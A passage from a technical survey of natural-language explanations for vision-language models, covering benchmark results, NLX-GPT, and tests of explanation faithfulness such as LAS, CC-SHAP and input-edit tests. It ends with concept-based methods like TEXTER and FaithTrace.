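| FME | Features weighted by the answering model | 63.2 | 58.5 | 58.5 | 60.1 |
| RVT | Names of detected objects | 67.1 | 59.4 | 61.8 | 62.8 |
| e-UG | Features from UNITER, which also gives the answer | 71.5 | 68.9 | 65.1 | 68.5 |
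| Human explanations | – | 84.5 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 79.3 |

RVT's second place shows that an explainer can be rated well without access to the internal features of the network that gave the answer. Its explainer receives a list of object names, the question and the predicted answer, yet it scored higher on average than PJ-X and FME, which do have access to those features. Kayser and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2's ability to write convincing explanations "without much anchoring on the image". They also left the Grad-CAM filter out of their version of FME because they found it hard to rebuild from the published description. Wu and Mooney had added that filter to make explanations faithful, and the benchmark has no score that would show the effect of removing it.

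### Why matching human sentences measures plausibility

Measures like CIDEr score an explanation by comparing its text with reference texts, so a given sentence gets the same score whatever the network's reasons were. For example, two networks might both answer "surfing", one because it detects the board and the other because it detects white water. The reference for both would be the annotator's sentence, "because the man is riding a wave on a surfboard". For the second network, "because there is white foam" would be more faithful than the annotator's sentence but would score lower.

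Ratings by people have the same limitation. The judges in *e-ViL* see the image, question, answer and explanation, but know nothing about the network. *Harnessing the Power of Multi-Task Pretraining for Ground-Truth Level Natural Language Explanations* (2022), which presents a later model for the same datasets, describes the benchmark's explanation score as based on participants' subjective ratings. "Ground-truth level" here means that people rate the model's explanations about as highly as human ones.

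The automatic measures aren't very good at predicting what people find convincing. If someone asks whether a girl is happy, one person may point to her smile and another to the goal her team scored. Both explanations may be good, yet they share few words. Kayser and colleagues compared ten automatic measures with human ratings of 3,566 generated explanations. The best had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the ratings. On VQA-X, where explanations are short and predictable, the best correlation was 0.44. On VCR, several common measures, including CIDEr, had no statistically significant relation to the ratings. Small differences in CIDEr between models are therefore weak evidence that one model's explanations are better.

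### One network for the answer and the explanation

Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022), in *NLX-GPT*, dropped the separate answering model. An image encoder called CLIP, which its developers had trained to match pictures with text, supplies the image features. A small version of GPT-2 then reads the question and writes the answer and explanation as a single sequence, such as "coffee because it is a dark liquid with a dark brown top". Training uses the ordinary loss for predicting the next word. With $a$ for the answer, $e$ for the explanation and $\theta$ for the weights of the language model, the loss splits into two terms:

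$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(a \mid I, Q) \;-\; \log p_\theta(e \mid I, Q, a).$$

Both terms train the same weights, which makes the model more efficient. NLX-GPT takes about 55 milliseconds per example and has 182 million parameters, while e-UG takes about 929 milliseconds and has 277 million. On VQA-X, NLX-GPT answered 83.1% of questions correctly and received a human rating of 83.2, compared with 80.5% and 71.5 for e-UG. On e-SNLI-VE, it was less accurate than e-UG (73.9% against 79.5%) and had a slightly lower rating. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of sharing weights, because NLX-GPT also has a different image encoder and extra training on image captions.

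Training a model to explain its answers may also improve the answers, because the explanations add information about the images. In *e-ViL*, training the model's answering and explaining parts together raised accuracy in six of seven comparisons. Four of the gains were half a percentage point or less, but the FME model's accuracy on the VCR dataset rose from 35.7% to 48.9%.

Sammani and colleagues make the stronger claim that a shared network connects the explanation to the reasoning that produced the answer. They criticise earlier systems for keeping the answering and explaining models completely independent. That description fits RVT better than PJ-X or Wu and Mooney's model, because the explainers in those two receive features from the answering model.

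Because the weights are shared, the explanation can draw on internal results that also led to the answer. But neither term of the loss rewards the network for doing this. The second term rewards words that resemble the annotator's, and the network may get those words from parts of the image that had no effect on the answer. The network also writes the answer first, so the words of the explanation can't influence it.

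A user can insert another model's answer after the question, and NLX-GPT will explain that answer. Sammani and colleagues present this feature as an advantage, but it also makes the gap easier to see. The probability of an explanation, $p_\theta(e \mid I, Q, a)$, depends on the image, the question and the answer, but not on which system produced the answer. NLX-GPT can therefore write a fluent defence of an answer that it would not have given.

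In a test of whether the explanations support the answers, a text-only network predicted each answer from the question and the explanation, without the image. It was correct for 77.8% of NLX-GPT's explanations on VQA-X, compared with 86.4% of human ones. On e-SNLI-VE, the figures were 73.4% and 93.1%. Most of NLX-GPT's explanations are therefore informative about the answer, but a good rationalisation would be too.

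Another test paired the same text with five similar images and measured how alike the resulting explanations were. The average similarity was 47.8 on VQA-X and 67.2 on e-SNLI-VE, on a scale where 100 means identical. Some similarity is justified because the text is the same, but the higher figure suggests that explanations on e-SNLI-VE depend heavily on the wording of the statement.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

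Later work has extended this approach. *Generative Visual Commonsense Answering and Explaining with Generative Scene Graph Constructing* (2025) adds a graph of the objects in a scene and their relations, because earlier models often got the relations wrong. *ChartQA-X* (2025) applies explanation training to questions about charts. KICNLE drafts an answer and an explanation, then uses each to revise the other. According to the survey *Exploring Advanced Techniques for Visual Question Answering* (2025), these revisions make answers and explanations more consistent with each other, and KICNLE's accuracy is higher than NLX-GPT's by 3.65 percentage points on VQA-X and 3.92 points on A-OKVQA, a dataset of questions that require outside knowledge.

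Consistency between answer and explanation can hide a serious problem, which is that a trivial change in a question's wording can change both. *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (Yeh, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a photograph of a woman skiing in goggles. Asked "Why is the woman wearing goggles?", the model answers that they protect her eyes and gives a matching explanation. When "using" replaces "wearing", it answers "to photograph" and explains that the woman is using a camera. Each explanation fits its answer, but the second pair contradicts the first.

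Yeh and colleagues produced such cases systematically in models built on the same small GPT-2 as NLX-GPT. They replaced words in the questions with synonyms and kept only versions close in meaning to the original. In the images, they removed an object that appeared in the explanation but in neither the question nor the answer, and expected a robust model to adapt its explanation to the edited picture. Both attacks made the explanations less similar to the human references. Adding short statements of background knowledge, written by GPT-4o, reduced this effect for the reworded questions.

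General-purpose vision-language models can now do these tasks without training on human explanations, though sometimes poorly. *CAuSE* (2025) reports results for LLaVA, an open model of this type. On e-SNLI-VE, fine-tuning raised LLaVA's F1 score, a measure of classification performance, from 33.1 to 64.3, but the single-word overlap between its explanations and the human references stayed at 0.22. On VQA-X, LLaVA reached an F1 of 88.1 without fine-tuning, yet its explanations shared almost no four-word sequences with the human ones. These results suggest that a model's classification performance and its similarity to human explanations can change independently.

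In joint generation, the model can write either the answer or the explanation first. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen-VL and LLaVA on the same questions in both orders. It used versions with about seven billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest current models. For statements in e-SNLI-VE that contradict the image, Qwen-VL's F1 score was 79.2 when it wrote the explanation first and 52.1 when it answered first. The two orders led to the same answer for only 58.1% of these items. In many of the other cases, the model must have answered first and then justified a conclusion it did not reach when it explained first. Formatting errors may account for part of the difference, since explanation-first output was more often hard to parse.

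Fine-tuning on both orders raised agreement on these items to 93.5%, with F1 scores of 87.4 and 88.4. Liang and colleagues obtained the training explanations by giving Qwen-VL the correct label for 100,000 items and having it write the reasons, much as Park and colleagues had asked their annotators to do.

Liang and colleagues treat agreement between the two orders as a sign of faithfulness, arguing that order should hardly matter if explanations reflect the model's reasoning. But a model whose explanations had no effect on its answers would also give the same answer in either order. In their results on a task that requires matching a caption to one of two images, high agreement clearly had another cause, which was that LLaVA nearly always picked the first image. When the second was correct, its accuracy was 0.8% in both orders, and its answers agreed 98.7% of the time.

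## How to test whether an explanation is faithful

Researchers can't check an explanation directly because they don't know the model's true reason, and human judges can't supply it because nobody can follow how billions of weights interact. Researchers therefore test for effects they would expect if the explanation were faithful. For instance, an observer who reads it should find it easier to predict the model's output, and removing the feature it cites should affect the output. Passing such a test doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, since something else may produce the same result.

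### Predicting the output from the explanation

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answers on two text tasks. The observer, called the simulator, is a language model that they trained to predict those answers.

The simulator's accuracy is a poor score by itself, because the simulator may be able to guess the output from the input alone, or the explanation may simply state the output. For example, one question in their data is about what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the options include "exhaustion". A model explained its answer by writing that such a runner is likely to be exhausted. Any generator given the answer could write this, whatever led the model to choose it. PJ-X's explanations probably leaked its answers to readers in the same way.

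Hase and colleagues don't throw leaking explanations away, because good explanations usually leak too. They estimate that human explanations do so about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in the other. They score the leaking and non-leaking explanations separately and give both groups equal weight. Let $s(\cdot)$ be 1 if the simulator predicts the model's output correctly from whatever stands in the brackets, and 0 otherwise. An explanation $e_i$ of the output for input $x_i$ leaks if $s(e_i) = 1$. With $n_k$ explanations in group $k$, the leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is

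$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,s(e_i)=k}\big[s(x_i,e_i)-s(x_i)\big],\qquad \text{LAS}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1\right).$$

In an invented set of 100 cases, 90 leak. The simulator gets 72 of these 90 right without the explanation and all 90 right with it, a gain of 0.20. It gets six of the other ten right without the explanation and four with it, a loss of 0.20. Its overall accuracy rises from 78% to 94%, but the LAS is 0.

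The adjustment makes a large difference. On a set of commonsense questions, the simulator was right 92.3% of the time with explanations from a network that answers first and then explains, and 90.1% of the time with human explanations, but the LAS was −1.3 percentage points for the network and 14.7 for the humans. Hase and colleagues also asked online workers to rate the explanations. The ratings showed no clear relation to LAS, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer. Human raters like those in *e-ViL* may therefore be partly rewarding explanations for repeating the answer in other words.

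LAS measures whether an explanation helps a simulator predict the classifier's output, and an unfaithful explanation can do this too. Suppose a bird classifier relies on open water, but its generator writes "red eye" whenever the classifier predicts "grebe". The simulator will learn to associate "red eye" with "grebe". It will then correctly predict that the classifier labels a swimming albatross a grebe, which it might not have predicted from the photograph alone. These explanations leak the label, but they still raise $\text{LAS}_1$.

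### Changing the input

A more direct test is to change the input and see whether the answer changes. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) propose two such tests for text in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. The first inserts a few words into the input. If the prediction changes and the new explanation mentions none of those words, they count the explanation as unfaithful.

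In one example, a model reads a caption about a man in a black suit and judges the statement "A tall person in a suit". It answers "neutral". When the statement is changed to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model answers "contradiction" and explains that a man is not a tall person. Adding the word "blue" changed the answer, but the explanation is about height.

A trained editor searched for such insertions by trying four candidates at each of four positions, and random adjectives and adverbs were also tried. Depending on the model, this search found an unfaithful explanation for 31% to 37% of test examples on e-SNLI, the text dataset behind e-SNLI-VE, and for 49% to 59% on a set of commonsense questions. Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading these figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness. A longer search would probably find more failures, and the test covers only the reasons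 that the editor inserts. An inserted word may also change the answer by shifting the model's focus to another part of the input, in which case an explanation that leaves the word out could still be faithful. The researchers expect this to be rare but didn't check. An explanation that repeated the whole input could never fail the test, because it would always mention the inserted word.

The second version builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checks whether the model makes the same prediction. For example, a model predicted "neutral", and its explanation was that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it predicted "entailment", so the stated reason doesn't lead to the original prediction. On e-SNLI, Atanasova and colleagues could rebuild inputs for fewer than half of the examples, and the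 test flagged 8% to 10% of all explanations. (These figures come from the paper's table; its text gives up to 14%.) On ComVE, a task where the model picks the sentence that defies common sense, the test flagged 23% to 40%. A model can also pass by reaching the same label for a new reason, which is fairly easy with only two or three labels.

A more recent variant edits the explanation itself. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) prompts a language model to answer the question from the explanation alone. Another prompt asks for the fewest changes to the explanation that would lead to a different answer, and the model then answers from the edited text. If the answer changes as intended, the wording controls the answer a model draws from the explanation. But the original answer may not have depended on that wording.

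The simplest edit to an image is to cover what the explanation cites, as Wickramanayake and colleagues did with the cardinal's cheek patch and crown. The result can mislead when the evidence is redundant. If a model answers "tennis" because it detects rackets and a net, either of which would have been enough, covering the rackets leaves the answer unchanged. The explanation "They are holding tennis rackets" then fails the test, although the rackets were part of the reason for the answer.

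### Comparing the inputs behind the answer and the explanation

Wu and Mooney's filter compared the objects that contributed to an answer with those that contributed to its explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, turned this idea into a general measure, CC-SHAP, which covers every part of the input and needs no edited examples. They argue that an explanation can be faithful only if the inputs contribute to it in much the same way as to the answer.

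CC-SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. The model's input consists of $N$ tokens (words, pieces of words or image patches). For any subset $S$ of them, let $\text{val}(S)$ be the probability of a particular output token when the model receives only that subset. The Shapley value of token $j$ is the average change in this probability when $j$ joins a subset of the others:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\not\ni j}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\big[\text{val}(S\cup\{j\})-\text{val}(S)\big].$$

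(The printed formula lacks a factor of $N$, which cancels in the next step.) The number of subsets doubles with each extra token, so in practice the method samples them, and it still takes around four minutes per example. It repeats the calculation for each of the $T$ tokens in an output, scales the values to make them comparable, and averages them:

$$c_j=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i|\phi_i^t|}.$$

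This gives one list of contributions for the answer, $c(A)$, and another for the explanation, $c(E)$. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

$$\text{CC-SHAP}=\cos\big(c(A),\,c(E)\big).$$

It is 1 if the contributions match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

The measure compares what influences a model's label with what influences the words of its explanation, which may differ from what those words describe. Suppose a model labels a photograph "western grebe" and explains that the bird has a red eye. The table gives invented probabilities for the label and for the phrase "red eye", treated as a single token, when parts of the photograph are covered.

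| Visible parts | Probability of "western grebe" | Probability of "red eye" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither eye nor water | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Eye only | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Water only | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.70 |

For the label, adding the eye raises the probability by 0.02 whether or not the water is visible, so the eye's Shapley value is 0.02. The water's is 0.78. For the phrase, the values are 0.10 for the eye and 0.50 for the water. The cosine similarity of (0.02, 0.78) and (0.10, 0.50) is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. But covering the eye lowers the probability of "western grebe" only from 0.90 to 0.88, so the label stays the same and the explanation fails the edit test. This result is correct, because the water pushed the model toward grebes, which in turn led it to write about red eyes. The water therefore drove both the label and the explanation, but the explanation doesn't mention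 it.

### What vision-language models draw on

*Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) applies CC-SHAP to four vision-language models from 2023 and 2024, each with seven billion parameters. It also adds up the contributions of all text tokens and all image patches, using similar numbers of each so that neither has an advantage. When the models answered ordinary questions about photographs, the text accounted for 85% to 97% of the total contribution. When they wrote explanations, the text's share was 1 to 30 percentage points lower, and the drop was larger for chains of thought than for explanations written after the answer.

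On VALSE, a benchmark in which a model has to tell a correct caption from a slightly altered one, three of the four models had negative CC-SHAP scores, and only mPLUG-Owl3, the newest, had positive ones. Two of the other three scored above zero when they gave free-form answers to questions. Parcalabescu and Frank wonder why models that hardly need the image to answer would use it when they explain their answers.

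A difference in image use between an answer and its explanation may not always mean the explanation is unfaithful. A sentence describing visible evidence needs more detail from the picture than a one-word answer does, even if that evidence is the true reason for the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that nobody can say how large the contributions should be. They also tested only 100 examples per dataset because the tests require a lot of computation, and much larger models have since appeared.

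Edit tests were even less informative. On questions with free-form answers, they produced scores of either 0% or 100%. One difficulty is deciding whether an answer has changed. After an edit that inserted the words "trial and error", one model changed its answer about a horse's location from "on the sidewalk" to "city intersection". The second answer is more accurate, but both could refer to the same place.

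### Trying the measures on variants of one model

A good measure of faithfulness should give a higher score to a model whose design makes faithful explanations more likely. Jakob Ambsdorf checked this in the master's thesis *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, using variants of e-UG, the best model in the *e-ViL* comparison. The explainer in e-UG normally receives features from the answering network, along with the question and the predicted answer as text. The text is redundant because the features already contain information about both, and the explainer may use the text alone to rationalise the answer. Ambsdorf removed the question, the answer or both, expecting each change to make the explanations more faithful. Another variant received the text without the features, so it could only rationalise.

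The main measure, Attribution-Similarity, resembles CC-SHAP but uses Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up derivatives along a path from a blank input to the real one. It compares the contributions $r$ to the answer and to the explanation separately for language and image. Each score is

$$S=\frac{1+\cos(r_{\text{answer}},\,r_{\text{explanation}})}{2},$$

so unrelated contributions score 0.5. The table also shows METEOR, an automatic measure of how well an explanation matches the human one.

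| What the explainer receives | VQA-X: language | VQA-X: image | VQA-X: METEOR | e-SNLI-VE: language | e-SNLI-VE: image | e-SNLI-VE: METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features, question and answer (e-UG) | 0.637 | 0.521 | 20.56 | 0.524 | 0.497 | 19.24 |
| Features and answer | 0.547 | 0.414 | 20.93 | 0.571 | 0.516 | 19.33 |
| Features and question | 0.481 | 0.562 | 22.10 | 0.586 | 0.501 | 19.58 |
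| Features only | 0.485 | 0.546 | 20.66 | 0.646 | 0.497 | 19.39 |
| Question and answer | 0.599 | – | 21.63 | 0.450 | – | 19.15 |
| Answer only | – | – | 17.97 | – | – | 8.75 |

The language scores on e-SNLI-VE follow the expected order exactly. Nothing else does. On VQA-X, the unmodified model has the highest language score, and the explainer without features comes second. The image scores on e-SNLI-VE all stay close to 0.5, which means that the image regions behind the answers and those behind the explanations were on average unrelated. Ambsdorf suggests that VQA-X may be too small for the variants to learn shared features, and that images may have had too little influence on e-SNLI-VE explanations to give a clear signal. (A third dataset, VCR, had to be left out because the retrained e-UG reached only half of its published accuracy there.)

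Two further measures check what happens to the answer when the model loses, or keeps only, the inputs that mattered most for the explanation. Let $m(x)$ be the answering network's confidence in its answer and $r_k$ the top $k$ per cent of those inputs. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=\operatorname{mean}_k\,[m(x)-m(x\setminus r_k)],\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\operatorname{mean}_k\,[m(x)-m(r_k)],$$

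where $k$ takes the values 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50. Confidence should fall a lot when the model loses these inputs and only a little when it keeps nothing else, so a faithful explainer should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. But the explainer without features had the best sufficiency score for language on both datasets, 0.13 on VQA-X and 0.10 on e-SNLI-VE, compared with 0.17 and 0.16 for the runners-up. It can't have reported the answering network's reasoning, as it had no access to it. Neither measure correlated with Attribution-Similarity on individual examples.

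The features-only variant, which had the best language score on e-SNLI-VE, matched human explanations about as closely as the original e-UG. Greater faithfulness therefore doesn't seem to have made the explanations less convincing, but the evidence is weak. Ambsdorf used only automatic measures, which predict human ratings poorly and didn't penalise the explainer without features. For a photograph of someone on a horse, that explainer wrote that a person "cannot be at a diner and at a restaurant at the same time".

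One of the highest-scoring explanations shows that the problem in the grebe example can arise in practice. The model answered "snowboarding" and mentioned snow in its explanation. The image score was 0.97 because the answer and the explanation both depended mainly on the snowboarder and the board. The snow contributed almost nothing to either, and Ambsdorf suspects that the model had just learned to associate snowboards with snow.

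### Models with a known reason

Experimenters can also test an explanation method on a model whose reasons they control. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* summarises a method by Camburu and colleagues, who train a network in two parts. The first part selects a small set of inputs, and the second makes the prediction from these alone. For some examples, they can then establish that particular inputs were irrelevant, so an explanation method that marks those inputs as important is wrong. They designed the test for methods that assign weights to inputs, such as heatmaps, and it doesn't check whether a method ranks the relevant inputs correctly.

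The same idea could work for sentences. Experimenters might add a small blue square to every training photograph of a grebe, then confirm that the classifier predicts "grebe" when they add the square to photographs of other birds. A faithful explanation of those predictions would have to mention the square. They would also need a second classifier that ignores the square, because a generator that mentions every blue square in a picture would pass with the first classifier but fail with the second, since it describes the photograph rather than the decision. A generator that passed both tests might still do worse at explaining decisions based on the subtler cues that classifiers learn from ordinary photographs.

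With language models, experimenters can add a reason for a particular answer to the prompt. For example, they can suggest an answer and check whether the model reports following the suggestion in its chain of thought. Parcalabescu and Frank object that the model may not recognise the suggestion as an influence, and so can hardly be expected to report it.

### Do these tests measure faithfulness at all?

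Parcalabescu and Frank object more broadly that the existing tests, including CC-SHAP, measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's answers and explanations fit together across inputs. Faithfulness concerns the computation inside the model, and a model could produce consistent outputs while using quite different computations for its answers and its explanations.

They support this by running the tests side by side on 11 language models. On e-SNLI, the share of LLaMA 2-7b's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2 scored either 0% or 100% on each of the five tests that tamper with the prompt or the chain of thought, because its answers hardly changed. A model whose answers don't respond to tampering passes a test that looks for unacknowledged influence from an inserted hint, but fails a test that requires the answer to change when the chain of thought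 is corrupted.

The tests can disagree and still be useful, because they check different consequences of faithfulness and an explanation may satisfy one and violate another. Atanasova and colleagues conclude this from the gap between their own two tests and recommend using several. Failing a test can be informative even if passing it isn't, provided that the consequence being tested really does follow from faithfulness. The "blue suit" explanation, for example, is hard to defend whatever the model was doing.

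Ambsdorf defends comparing attributions, but concedes that two computations can depend on the same inputs and still differ. For example, one program might return the second of two numbers, while another only reports whether that number is zero. Ambsdorf still thinks that if the inputs' contributions to answers and explanations matched across a large set of difficult tasks, it would be reasonable to assume that the explainer was modelling the answering network. This seems too generous, because an explainer that responds to the same inputs as the classifier, and then writes whatever people usually say about the predicted label, would match on every photograph.

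Parcalabescu and Frank mention two refinements from 2024 that narrow the gap. Siegel and colleagues compare the model's output probabilities before and after an edit, which avoids having to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Matton and colleagues compare the influences stated in an explanation with those they measure by editing the input, so their test takes the explanation's content into account. Parcalabescu and Frank think both methods still measure self-consistency, and that progress may depend on methods that examine the model's internal workings.

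## Putting a fixed classifier's features into words

A generator that imitates human explanations learns its reasons from people who knew nothing about the network. Since 2023, several research groups have instead taken a trained classifier, left it unchanged, and looked for words that match its features. Most of their methods need no human explanations. These methods still follow the implicit approach, but the classifier's internal values now help determine what the words are about. A faithful explanation must translate the features into language correctly. It must also pick out the features that mattered to the decision, because some of what a classifier detects in a picture doesn't affect its decision.

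### Describing what each layer contains

*DeViL* (Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues, 2023) translates a vision network's features into words but doesn't check whether those features affected the prediction. It places a trainable network between a frozen vision network and a frozen language model. The trainable network converts the features at one spot in the picture, taken from one layer, into ten vectors. The language model treats these vectors as the beginning of a text and continues it in words. For a photograph of a pizza, the last layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, yields "pizza on a wooden table", and an earlier layer yields "a plate of food at the table".

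The training data are three million captioned images from the web. Since a caption describes a whole picture, Dani and colleagues train on features averaged over all locations. They leave out randomly chosen locations and layers at each training step so that the network learns to work from a single location or layer. When the network described pictures from the last layer alone, it reached a CIDEr score of 75.9 if trained with both kinds of omission and 4.7 if trained with neither.

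With CLIP as the vision network and all layers available, DeViL scored 86.3, compared with 71.8 for ClipCap, a lightweight captioning system, and 104.4 for LEMON, a larger captioning system. DeViL also matched human descriptions of the images that most activate a neuron slightly better than MILAN, an earlier system that describes single neurons.

A language model can achieve some of this resemblance to human text by filling gaps with typical phrases. DeViL's maps of how strongly each spot in a picture supports a given word provide better evidence that the text depends on the features. For a picture containing the written word "pizza", the maps for CLIP networks highlight the writing, while the map for a ResNet-50 trained only on labelled photographs doesn't. Other researchers had already found that CLIP responds to written words.

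Like the 2016 bird generator, DeViL has no access to the weights that the classifier's last layer gives to the features, so it may mention a grebe's red eye when the water led to the label. Dani and colleagues compared DeViL's maps with Grad-CAM's by removing or restoring the highlighted pixels and measuring the change in the class probability. Across three layers of a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM did better in five of six comparisons, which is unsurprising because only Grad-CAM uses the derivative of the class score.

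### Matching features to phrases

Text-To-Concept, which Moayeri and colleagues introduced in 2023, chooses from a list of phrases. It relies on CLIP's feature space, where a picture lies near the texts that fit it. The classifier has its own feature space and has never encountered any text. Text-To-Concept connects the two spaces with a simple map,

$$h(z) = Wz + b,$$

where $z$ is the classifier's feature vector. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ so that $h(z)$ comes as close as possible to CLIP's own vector for the same picture. It requires only pictures, and a fifth of the training images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, is enough. The explanation consists of the phrases whose CLIP vectors have the highest cosine similarity to $h(z)$.

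This procedure selects whatever is prominent in the picture. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) gives an example in which a classifier labels a photograph "cat" and Text-To-Concept returns "cushions".

The map itself may also lose information. Suppose a classifier recognises grebes partly by a fine ripple texture that CLIP barely encodes. That texture does little to predict CLIP's vector, so training need not give it much weight in $W$, and no phrase can then reveal it. Yamauchi and colleagues point out that the mapped features work well for classifying pictures by comparing them with text. This shows that the map preserves a lot of information about what is in a picture, but the classifier may have relied on other information.

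### Isolating the features that mattered

Yamauchi and colleagues developed TEXTER to separate the cat from the cushions. It first estimates how much each feature contributes to the class score, using Integrated Gradients on the feature vector instead of the input. Each estimate is the feature's value multiplied by an average derivative of the score. TEXTER keeps the six features with the highest estimates and generates an artificial picture, the concept image, that activates them as strongly as possible. It then searches for the phrases that best match this image. For the cat, it finds "whisker spots".

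Each feature in a transformer tends to mix several things. TEXTER therefore uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts the feature vector into a list eight times as long in which only a tenth of the entries are active. To check whether the concept images reproduce the decisions they are supposed to explain, Yamauchi and colleagues ran the classifier on them, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For the transformer ViT, the classifier gave the concept image the original label in 11% of cases without the autoencoder and 99% with it. The autoencoder lowered this share for the older convolutional networks, including a drop from 79% to 48% for a ResNet-50 pretrained with a method called DINO.

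TEXTER's main scores measure how similar its phrases are to its own concept images. This favors TEXTER, because it selects phrases for that similarity. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, its phrases had a CLIP similarity of 0.238 to the concept images, against 0.231 for Text-To-Concept. When Yamauchi and colleagues instead compared the phrases with the original photographs, the kind of image Text-To-Concept uses to choose its phrases, Text-To-Concept scored higher, with 0.317 against 0.311 for TEXTER.

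A masking test is more informative. A separate network located the region each phrase refers to, and the researchers revealed or removed that region while tracking the class score. TEXTER did better than Text-To-Concept and random phrases on all five classifiers, though sometimes by a small margin. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that masking can't distinguish "cat body" from "striped pattern", because both phrases refer to nearly the same pixels.

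### Measuring a phrase's effect on the class score

FaithTrace, a later method from the same group, leaves out the concept image and tests each phrase on the classifier's features. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, ask how much the class score would change if the features moved slightly toward the phrase. They first find the direction in feature space that most quickly increases the similarity between $h(z)$ and the phrase's CLIP vector $t$:

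$$v_t = \nabla_z \cos\big(h(z),\, t\big), \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{\lVert v_t\rVert}.$$

If $g_c(z)$ is the score for class $c$, a small step of size $\epsilon$ in this direction changes it by

$$g_c(z+\epsilon \hat v_t) - g_c(z) \approx \epsilon\,\nabla_z g_c(z)\cdot \hat v_t.$$

The dot product on the right is a directional derivative. FaithTrace computes it for every phrase and outputs the phrases with the largest positive values.

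Suppose a classifier has only three features and the gradient of its "grebe" score is $(0.8, -0.2, 0.1)$. If the direction for "red eye" is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, the influence is

$$0.8\times 0.6 + (-0.2)\times 0.8 + 0.1\times 0 = 0.32.$$

A step of 0.1 toward "red eye" would therefore raise the grebe score by about 0.032. A phrase with the direction $(-0.6, 0.8, 0)$ would have an influence of −0.64. A negative value means moving the features toward the phrase lowers the class score, so the phrase doesn't support the prediction, even if it describes the photograph correctly.

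Yamauchi and colleagues tested FaithTrace with the same five classifiers they had used for TEXTER. The table shows results for the single best phrase on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a ResNet-50 and a transformer, DINO ViT-S/8.

| Method | ResNet-50: mean influence | ResNet-50: share negative | DINO ViT-S/8: mean influence | DINO ViT-S/8: share negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random phrase | −0.041 | 85.5% | −0.027 | 78.7% |
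| Text-To-Concept | 0.014 | 39.0% | 0.003 | 48.7% |
| TEXTER | 0.031 | 25.4% | −0.008 | 62.5% |
| FaithTrace | 0.060 | 3.6% | 0.047 | 4.2% |

No method could have outscored FaithTrace in this comparison, because all four choose from the same list and FaithTrace picks the phrase with the highest influence. The scores do show how far the other methods fall below this maximum. Yamauchi and colleagues also moved the features by larger steps, up to 32% of the vector's length, and measured the classifier's confidence. FaithTrace again came first on every classifier, but these steps follow the same direction as the original score, so the test is hardly independent.

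On DINO ViT-S/8, most of TEXTER's phrases have a negative influence, and Text-To-Concept does better. In the earlier masking test, TEXTER beat Text-To-Concept on the same type of network, so the two tests give opposite answers about which method is more faithful. They used different photographs and different final layers, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

The results for random phrases are also odd. Language models wrote these phrases to suit the class, yet moving the features toward them usually lowered the class score. The classifiers may ignore most of what people associate with a class, or moving toward almost any text may disturb the features in a way that has little to do with the text's meaning. Scoring phrases written for unrelated classes would help to distinguish these explanations.

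Generated pictures give some evidence that the directions match the meanings of the phrases. Yamauchi and colleagues moved the features a long way toward a phrase and generated a picture to match the result. The picture for "vibrant blue plumage" showed blue, feather-like structures, and the one for "perched on rock" showed rocky textures. However, these are a few selected examples.

Gaps in the map $h$ also limit FaithTrace. Suppose the third feature in the toy classifier is the ripple texture, and $W$ gives it no weight. Every phrase direction then has a zero in third place. Even if the gradient were $(0.8, -0.2, 5)$, so that the texture mattered far more than the other features, "red eye" would still score 0.32 and no phrase's score would reflect the texture.

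### Influence and contribution

A more basic problem is that influence measures what would raise the class score, which may differ from what produced it. In a standard ResNet, the last layer multiplies the features by fixed weights and adds up the results, so the gradient of the grebe score is the same for every photograph. The photograph affects the influence only through the phrase's direction and the list of phrases. If a grebe has turned its head away, moving the features toward "red eye" may still raise the score considerably, so FaithTrace could return "red eye" even though no eye is visible. TEXTER's estimate avoids this mistake at the level of features because it multiplies the derivative by the feature's value, which makes the estimate zero for an inactive feature.

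FaithTrace's most interesting example is a photograph of a jay that a classifier labelled "little blue heron". Text-To-Concept returned "bird in motion", with a slightly negative influence, and FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat". FaithTrace's explanation is plausible because most training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands. If it is correct, the classifier relies on habitat, like the invented one that recognises grebes by open water. Researchers could test this by replacing the background and checking whether the label changes.

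### Whether the real reason is on the list

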